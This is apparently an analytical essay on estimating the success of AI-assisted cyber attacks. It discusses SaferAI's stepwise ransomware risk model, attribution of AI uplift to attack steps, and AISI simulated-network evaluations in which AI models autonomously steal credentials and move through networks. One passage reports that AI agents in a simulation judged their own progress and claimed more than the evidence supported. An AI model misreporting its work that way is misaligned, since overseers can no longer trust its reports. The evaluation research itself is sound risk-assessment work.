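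The people who saw spinners judged single spinners much more accurately than sets, so multiplying their own answers would usually have brought them closer to the truth. The spinner sets resemble an attack more closely than the almanac questions do, because the answer is the product of the chances of several required steps. The people who mostly kept to the limit also rated sets of three equal spinners about twice as likely as sets with the same joint chance but one very small black sector. If experts react the same way, they will overrate an attack with no obvious bottleneck, such as the ransomware attack, more than one with a single nearly impossible step.

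Practice doesn't seem to stop people overestimating the chance that two events will both happen. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students watch a computer draw marbles from five boxes. The students then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing a particular pair from two. They overestimated the chances of single draws by 3 to 4 percentage points and those of pairs by 17 to 18. After watching twice as many draws, they were better at ranking the pairs from least to most likely, but overestimated their chances by as much as before.

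Most students seemed to average the two chances instead of multiplying them, giving more weight to the lower one. With 80% of the weight on the lower chance, events of 50% and 80% average to 56%, but the true figure is 40%. An average can't fall below its lowest input, so anyone who judged the ransomware attack this way would say at least 50%, the value for Execution. In a second experiment, students overestimated less when they could see each event's chance as they answered. An analyst who wants a direct estimate could therefore show the expert the list of steps with the expert's own numbers beside them.

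People make the opposite error when any one of several events is enough. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people's choices between gambles implied that they overestimated the chance of all the events happening and underestimated the chance of at least one happening. Fischhoff found the same with his 12 sets. The chance that at least one set would pay out was 45.5%, and people's answers were lower than their own estimates for the separate sets implied. An expert who judges an attack as a whole may therefore overestimate its chance of success because the sequence of steps is plausible, and may underestimate the risk to a company with dozens of possible ways in.

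Participants in these experiments knew only what they could work out about the whole from its parts, but security experts may know more. A penetration tester who has spent years working on small companies has seen how often complete attacks succeed, and can estimate from that record instead of from the individual steps. Testers like this should be less likely to overrate a chain than experts who have studied only particular techniques.

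### Splitting by cases

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) gives the clearest evidence that asking for the parts improves probability estimates. In two experiments, graduate business students judged 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or through a related event. To judge whether a city has more than a million people, for example, someone might first estimate the chance that it is a national capital, then the chance that it has more than a million people if it is a capital and if it isn't. The estimate is the average of the last two numbers, weighted using the first. Students repeated the questionnaire so the researchers could check how consistent their answers were.

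The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Someone who says 90% and is wrong loses 0.81 points, while someone who says 60% and is wrong loses 0.36. Answers worked out through a related event were more consistent and more accurate. The researchers attribute this to averaging, which cancels random errors and makes answers less extreme.

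The students were dividing cases, as in the earlier example of gangs with and without a ready-made exploit, and the result agrees with the reduction in random error that Ravinder and colleagues analysed. It gives little support to splitting an attack into a chain of required steps. Less extreme answers help when people are overconfident, but when every step is likely to succeed, each one lowers the product.

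### Why long chains come out low

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when an analyst lists possible events, the probabilities people give drift towards an equal share for each. A list can have this effect even when it looks neutral.

Suppose an analyst asks how gangs gain administrator rights and offers two answers, "dumping passwords" and "any other way". Estimates tend towards 50% for each. If the analyst lists exploits, badly configured accounts and stolen login tokens separately and keeps "any other way" as a fifth answer, estimates tend towards 20% for each, so the total for everything other than password dumping moves from 50% towards 80%. Listing a possibility separately gives it more weight, while an unlisted one shares "any other way" with everything else the analyst forgot. The weights in a CHOICE calculation are open to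 this effect because they are shares of this kind.

A step that either succeeds or fails also has two listed outcomes, so the same effect would pull its estimate towards 50%. If the experts' answers for the ransomware model had moved a tenth of the way from the model's likely values towards 50%, the total would fall from 6.4% to 4.8%, and if they had moved a quarter of the way, to 3.1%.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general problem the multiple stage fallacy. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on an online forum, cites him and the writer Gwern for the claim that multiplying stages reliably gives too low a probability. This happens partly because people leave out other routes to the same outcome, or forget that an attacker who has passed several steps is probably better than average, and partly because they are reluctant to give answers close to 100%.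 Suppose each of nine steps has a true chance of 97% once the attacker has reached it. The attack succeeds 76% of the time, but an expert who says 90% for each step gets 39%. With 27 such steps, the attack succeeds 44% of the time and the expert's estimate falls to 6%.

"Reliably" is too strong as a general claim, since an estimator who is too generous at every step gets a product that is too high. But the error from being cautious near 100% grows with the number of steps, and nearly all of it comes from steps that look too easy to matter.

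Overrating a chain makes direct estimates too high and caution makes products too low, so a number between the two can be more accurate than either. If a direct estimate is three times too high and a product three times too low, their geometric mean (the square root of the two multiplied together) is exactly right. MacGregor and Armstrong mention earlier work in which participants who had two estimates of the same quantity from different methods usually chose a number between them. But an expert who works mostly for well-defended clients could give too low an answer by either method, and any number in between would also be too low. When the two estimates are far apart, it is more useful to ask the expert which one they believe and why.

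### Evidence on forecasts

The review of question decomposition quotes a 2006 survey of forecasting research by Lawrence and colleagues, who found surprisingly little work on whether splitting helps. Few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group that judged the whole. Lawrence and colleagues also note that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when the number of questions tires people out. Fatigue may have affected SaferAI's experts, who had 50 questions to answer twice.

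The experiments that found gains in forecasting mostly split a series of past values into a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation. This is very different from multiplying the chances of successive events, which is why the review calls the evidence weak. A reader of the review added that people who answer several questions also think for longer, so any gain might come from the extra effort. A fair test would allow the same amount of time whether or not a forecast is split. The review suggests having four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each forecast, choosing at random whether to split it, which would produce 70 forecasts in less than six hours.

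### SaferAI and its critic

In 2026 a critic argued to SaferAI's researchers that cybersecurity experts would probably do better if someone described an AI model to them in detail and asked directly how much damage it would cause in a year. An expert answering that question can consider anything that seems important, whereas a figure calculated by multiplying separate estimates reflects only the factors the analyst included.

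The critic's examples were mostly about how people respond to attacks. Profitable attacks attract more attacks. Companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, and attackers run out of easy targets. Governments may step in, and defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software. SaferAI's models assume that defences stay as they are. Some of these responses would change only the number of attacks, but better defences and fewer easy targets would lower the probability that an attack succeeds. An analyst can keep the steps and reduce the problem by fixing a date and telling the experts how far defences will have improved by then. An expert asked for one number may also forget these responses, since the question doesn't mention them.

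SaferAI's researchers had said that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. The critic thought this was a bad reason to prefer such questions, because if experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. The organisers hide that disagreement when they impose one model on everyone.

Suppose two experts both say that a gang gets in 40% of the time, then spreads 50% of the time, then encrypts the files 75% of the time. The product is 15%. One of them also believes that the gang could go through a supplier, a separate route that works 20% of the time. If the routes are independent, that expert's total is 32%. Asking about the whole attack would reveal this difference, which questions about the three steps would miss.

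The researchers replied that experts who disagree about a total may be picturing different attacks. In the ransomware model, an expert who thinks stealing the data is enough would say 8.0% where another says 6.4%, even though they agree about every step. Narrow questions fix one shared scenario, so any remaining disagreement is about the numbers. That disagreement can still be large, as it was in the pilot study with one malware step. The researchers conceded that analysts might want experts to bring their own interpretations, because averaging over different assumptions could make the result more accurate. They had no good counterargument and hadn't tested the idea.

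To support narrow questions, the researchers reported that experts in their workshops had found them easier to think about. They also cited older research from a standard textbook on elicitation, including *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, but acknowledged that it might not apply to models like theirs. They weren't sure that any benefit of asking narrow questions would remain after they combined the answers.

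They have not tested the two approaches against each other because, they said, cybersecurity experts' time and cost prevented it. One scenario cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks. They would like to do both and use direct estimates to find out where the detailed model is unrealistic. Asking directly about the whole attack in the ransomware study would have added five questions, one for each level of AI ability, to the existing 50. Half of the experts would need to answer them before seeing the steps, since the steps would influence their answers.

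### Dividing the uplift among the steps

The researchers' other argument was that a detailed model shows where the risk comes from. Suppose experts directly estimate that AI raises the gang's chance of success from 6.4% to 10%. Even if both numbers are right, they don't show whether AI helped the gang break in or spread through the network. An AI developer needs to know this to decide what to block, and a company needs to know it to decide what to defend.

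SaferAI divides the increase among the steps using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint gain among its contributors. The analyst adds AI's help to one step at a time, records how much each addition raises the total, repeats this for every possible order, and averages the results for each step.

Suppose an attack has two steps, A and B, each with a 50% chance of success, and AI raises A to 80% and B to 60%. The chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from 25% to 48%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the analyst applies A's increase first, A adds 15 points and B adds 8. In the reverse order, A adds 18 points and B adds 5. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 16.5 points and B adds 6.5, which sum to the full 23.

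SaferAI measures the gain on a logarithmic scale, where the order stops mattering for a chain of required steps. Each step's share is then

share of step i = ln(pᵢ with AI / pᵢ without AI) / ln(P with AI / P without AI)

where P is the chance that the whole attack succeeds. The table applies this formula to the simulated experts' most likely values for the ransomware steps.

| Step | Share of uplift, AI of October 2025 | Share of uplift, all benchmark tasks solved |
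|---|---|---|
| Initial Access | 20% | 34% |
| Execution | 42% | 25% |
| Privilege Escalation | 17% | 22% |
| Lateral Movement | 16% | 12% |
| Impact | 5% | 7% |

SaferAI's analysis of this scenario used the human experts' answers and reached a different result. With the AI of late 2025, Privilege Escalation accounted for most of the increase in the probability of attack success, and Lateral Movement for little. With an AI model that solves every benchmark task, the steps contributed more evenly. A developer who trusted the simulated experts would therefore first address the help AI gives attackers in running malicious code, while one who trusted the human experts would first address its help in gaining administrator rights.

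The attribution needs accurate judgments of the relative improvements, but not an accurate total, because errors in the baseline cancel out of the shares. The two groups of experts disagree about the relative improvements even though their probabilities were within 6% of each other on average. At Privilege Escalation, the simulated experts' estimate rose from 70% to 76%, a relative increase of 9%. A 6% error in the higher number could shrink or enlarge that increase by two thirds.

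SaferAI left four steps out of its questions because they were already likely to succeed, so those steps get no share of the uplift. If the AI of 2025 had halved the chance of failure at each, together they would account for 37% of the uplift, nearly as much as Execution does in the table.

Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found the most uplift at Execution, Impact and Initial Access, but the results varied widely. In the ransomware model, for example, Impact contributes only 5%. They also found that none of their four risk factors explains most of the increase in yearly damage. Depending on the scenario, AI increases the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage. A tactic that accounts for much of the rise in success may therefore account for little of the rise in harm.

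A step with a large share of the uplift isn't necessarily a bottleneck, which is a step where attacks often fail. SaferAI measures bottlenecks by each step's share of the logarithm of the overall success probability, ln pᵢ / ln P. With the ransomware model's likely values, Execution accounts for 25%, Initial Access for 19%, Lateral Movement for 16% and Privilege Escalation for 13%. But SaferAI reports that without AI, Privilege Escalation is a tighter bottleneck than Lateral Movement, probably because its calculation used the full range of estimates. The range for Privilege Escalation is wide and has a mean of about 60%, below the likely value of 70%. SaferAI also reports that the two steps swap places once gangs use the AI of 2025. This would be a useful warning to defenders if the order without AI didn't depend on whether the calculation uses likely values or full ranges.

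When an attack requires every step in a chain, the effect of a safeguard follows directly from the shares. In the simulated experts' estimates, the AI of 2025 raises the attack success probability to 10.3%. If a developer could stop its model from helping with Execution and nothing else changed, the probability would fall to 8.4%. The effect doesn't follow from the shares when steps are alternatives. Suppose two routes into a network always fail without AI and always work with it. Each route gets half of the credit, but blocking AI's help with only one of them leaves the gang's chance of getting in at 100%.

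## Comparing step estimates with complete attacks

Analysts can check estimates of cyber attack success against records of what gangs have achieved, or against attacks on simulated networks, where testers see every attempt from start to finish.

### The ransomware model's own checks

In the ransomware model, a ten-person gang makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them, or about 13. Historically, gangs have had three or four successes per person per year, which would be 30 to 40 for a gang of ten. The model's estimate therefore seems to be about a third of the real number.

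This comparison is partly circular, because two of the three estimates from which Murray and colleagues chose 200 attempts assume a success rate:

- 350, from about 35 successes per gang and an assumed success rate of 10%
- 400, from the 12 ransom payments a year that they thought a gang needs to stay motivated, a 10% success rate and a 30% chance of payment
- 150, from the working time that each attempt takes

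Using 6.4% instead of 10% would have made the first two about 550 and 625, both above the model's high value of 500. The model also misses the motivational target of 12 payments a year, since thirteen successes with a 30% chance of payment give about four.

The estimate of 150 attempts depends on how far attempts get, even though it doesn't use a success rate. Murray and colleagues assumed that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days and a quarter last ten, for an average of 4.25 days. Their step probabilities imply earlier failures, with 70% of attempts over by the end of Execution and only 12% getting past Lateral Movement. If the 70% take one day each, the 12% take ten and the remaining 18% take five, the average is 2.8 days, which gives the gang time for about 50% more attempts.

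A bigger problem is that Murray and colleagues define an affiliate as a ten-person gang, but their historical calculation treats figures per affiliate as figures per person. The table converts the evidence into success rates at 200 attempts per gang, with an affiliate counted either as a gang or as one person. LockBit and RansomHub are criminal groups that supply ransomware to affiliates.

| Evidence | Successes per year | Success rate if an affiliate is a ten-person gang | Success rate if an affiliate is one person |
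|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit, about 2,500 victims over four years | 3 per affiliate | 1.5% | 15% |
| LockBit, first four months of 2025 | 4 to 5 per affiliate | 2–2.5% | 20–25% |
| RansomHub, February 2025 | 6 per affiliate | 3% | 30% |
| Two convicted LockBit affiliates | 4 to 6 per person | Does not apply | 20–30% |

The model's 6.4% lies between the two readings of the record, so it could be several times too high or several times too low. The figures in the rows are also rough. Murray and colleagues assumed that RansomHub had as many affiliates as LockBit, and the two convicted men were probably more active than most affiliates.

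Two other checks compare the model's earnings with outside figures. In the model, each gang takes $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or perhaps $150,000 per person after the supplier's share and other costs. Murray and colleagues find this plausible compared with a Russian security professional's salary of about $30,000, though low compared with the $1.9 million that one LockBit affiliate allegedly extorted in three years. They then scale the gangs' earnings up to an estimated 3,000 people in the trade and get $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that Chainalysis reported worldwide in 2024.

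These checks would catch a tenfold error in the gangs' income. They can't test the success rate separately, because 100 attempts at 12.8% would bring in the same money as 400 at 3.2%. The figure of 3,000 people is also an estimate, based on assumed numbers of affiliates for each supplier.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An AI model working on its own starts with access to the network but no login, and has to steal data from a protected database. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the attack crosses four subnets and about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving between machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes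 Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

Each run had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished in ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in three of ten runs.

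AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May 2026 a later version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three, although its first reported result was two. In newer results, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the whole simulation, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

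### Equal steps or a few hard ones

The simplest model of these runs gives every step the same probability p and ends a run at its first failure. If 30% of runs finish, then

p³² = 0.30, so p = 0.30^(1/32) = 0.963

The chance of completing at least k steps is pᵏ, so the average number of completed steps is

p + p² + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²) / (1 − p) = 18.3

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs. Its three finished runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 each. If every step were equally hard, we would expect failed runs to average about 12 steps, and seven of them would average 18 or more only about one time in twenty.

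Claude Opus 4.6 also finished less often than the equal-steps model predicts. Its average of 16 steps implies a 95.3% chance of success at each step, so 22% of runs should finish, and the chance that none of ten would finish is about 9%. A few hard steps in the middle or later part of the chain would lead to this pattern in both models. The table shows how different sets of steps could produce results like Mythos Preview's.

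| Step probabilities | Runs that finish | Average steps | Where failed runs stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 96.3% | 30% | 18 | Anywhere |
| All 97.6% | 46% | 22 | Anywhere |
| Step 19 at 30%, all others 100% | 30% | 22 | After step 18 |
| Step 10 at 70%, step 25 at 43%, all others 100% | 30% | 22 | After step 9 or step 24 |

The last two rows fit both reported numbers, while the first two each fit only one. But ten runs is a small sample. If the true completion rate were 46%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer of the ten runs finished. AISI's posts chart the average and the range from the worst run to the best, which can't show whether the failed runs stopped at the same steps.

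The token budget could also make failed runs end at similar points. If steps take similar numbers of tokens, models that use up their budget will usually stop about equally far along, even if no step is especially hard. AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget grew, up to the 100 million token limit. Runs at several budgets could distinguish the two explanations, since a hard step would keep stopping runs at the same point, while runs limited by budget would get further as it rose.

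Another simulation gives better evidence for hard steps. In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to spread through a network in two scenarios, which a human expert had divided into nine and ten subtasks. The models had difficulty mostly with obtaining credentials and moving between machines. In the second scenario, no model reached the last three subtasks.

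Lohrasbi and colleagues scored difficulty by how many more tokens, attempts and hours one model used than the others did on the same subtask, so a subtask that was equally hard for every model would score zero. They also analysed only the best run in each setting, so the failure rate at each step can't be estimated. Their list of hard steps overlaps with the ransomware model's, where Lateral Movement is 65% and Privilege Escalation, which includes password dumping, is 70%. The list can't be used to check Execution, the ransomware model's lowest value, because their network did nothing to block malicious code.

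The Last Ones also shows how precise an estimate of many small steps has to be. If 32 equal steps give a 30% chance overall, an expert who estimates 95% for each step gets 19% overall, and one who estimates 98% gets 52%. With nine equal milestones, each would have an 87.5% chance, and estimates of 85% and 90% would give 23% and 39% overall. If one hard step explains the failures, an expert could do well by recognising that step and judging it carefully, but small errors on the 31 easy steps would outweigh that judgement.

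### What the simulations leave out

AISI states that The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alerts. AISI also says its early simulations begin once the attacker has access to the network, so they omit Initial Access. They also can't show whether a security team would have stopped the attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders also had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of the 32 steps. Mythos Preview's 30% would fall to 16%. At 5% per step, it would fall to 6%. The ransomware model gives a gang that already has access a 10.7% chance of completing its attack, and its values account for detection. The gap between 10.7% and 30% could come from the lack of defenders against Mythos Preview, the attacker's ability or the layout of the network, so it is not evidence that the ransomware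 model's estimate is too low.

AISI's newer simulation, Zero Energy, adds a separate workstation for administrators and software that automatically blocks malicious programs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI also planted no route to the goal. The simulation still has no security team, human or AI, and a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services sooner than AISI intended.

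Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that ran to the end. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency also thought that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

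Zero Energy is less useful than The Last Ones for testing step estimates. All twelve runs succeeded, so the success rate is probably above 78%, but there are no stopping points to compare. Zero Energy also has no planted route, so models may take different paths, and an analyst would first have to sort each run's actions into a common set of steps.

### What a proper test would need

Multiplying the success rates measured at each step of a set of attack runs can't test a step-based estimate, because the product always equals the share of those runs that succeeded. In the first example, 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.75 = 0.15, which matches the 15 successes in 100 attempts. The step estimates have to come from another source, such as experts or tests of single steps.

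AISI could start a model at each step of The Last Ones, with the passwords and access it would have gained by then. Multiplying the success rates for each step would give a prediction to compare with complete runs. The nearest published figures come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once and succeeded 59% of the time on complete scenarios. These figures aren't enough to test the product rule, because they don't include the success rate on each single task. A model that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries.

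Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* says that models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. It concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. This seems backwards, since a test that misses such failures would make a model look more capable than it is.

More runs would make the estimated success rate more precise. Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, while 30 in 100 would narrow that to between 21% and 40%. The Decoder reports that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 100 runs would cost about $8,500, less than SaferAI spent on expert estimates for one scenario. To make the results more relevant to companies, AISI would also have to add defenders who respond, which Sperisen and colleagues recommend for tests of this kind.

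Testing step estimates for criminal gangs requires a list of attempts that includes the failures. All attempts must start from the same point, such as the first use of an exploit, and the analyst must know the gang's size and resources from evidence other than the outcome. The list should record the last step each attempt passed and whether it ended because a defence blocked it, the company expelled the gang or the gang gave up. Someone other than the attacker should confirm what each step achieved. In the simulation by Lohrasbi and colleagues, AI models judged their own progress, and their explanations of successes tended to claim more than the evidence supported.

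Even a short list would narrow the range of historical estimates. In 50 attempts by ten-person gangs, a 2% success rate would produce about one success and a 20% rate about ten. Checking the steps takes more attempts because fewer gangs reach the later ones. If the ransomware model is right, 100 attempts would test Initial Access 100 times, Execution 60 times and Privilege Escalation 30 times, but Impact only eight times. This distribution of tests suits the model fairly well because the first three steps have by far the widest ranges.

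Professional penetration testers could produce such a list by imitating an OC3 gang, but their clients are probably better defended than most organizations. Records seized from a ransomware supplier would describe real gangs, but might leave out attempts that failed before the gang needed the supplier's software.

To compare the two methods, experts would have to give both a step-based estimate and a direct one before anyone saw the results. The comparison would need several scenarios, because each type of attack has only one true success rate and a poor method can land near it by luck. Gangs make enough attempts for such a comparison. The state attacks in SaferAI's scenarios 7 to 9 are much rarer and mostly secret, so a list of attempts long enough to test those estimates may never exist.
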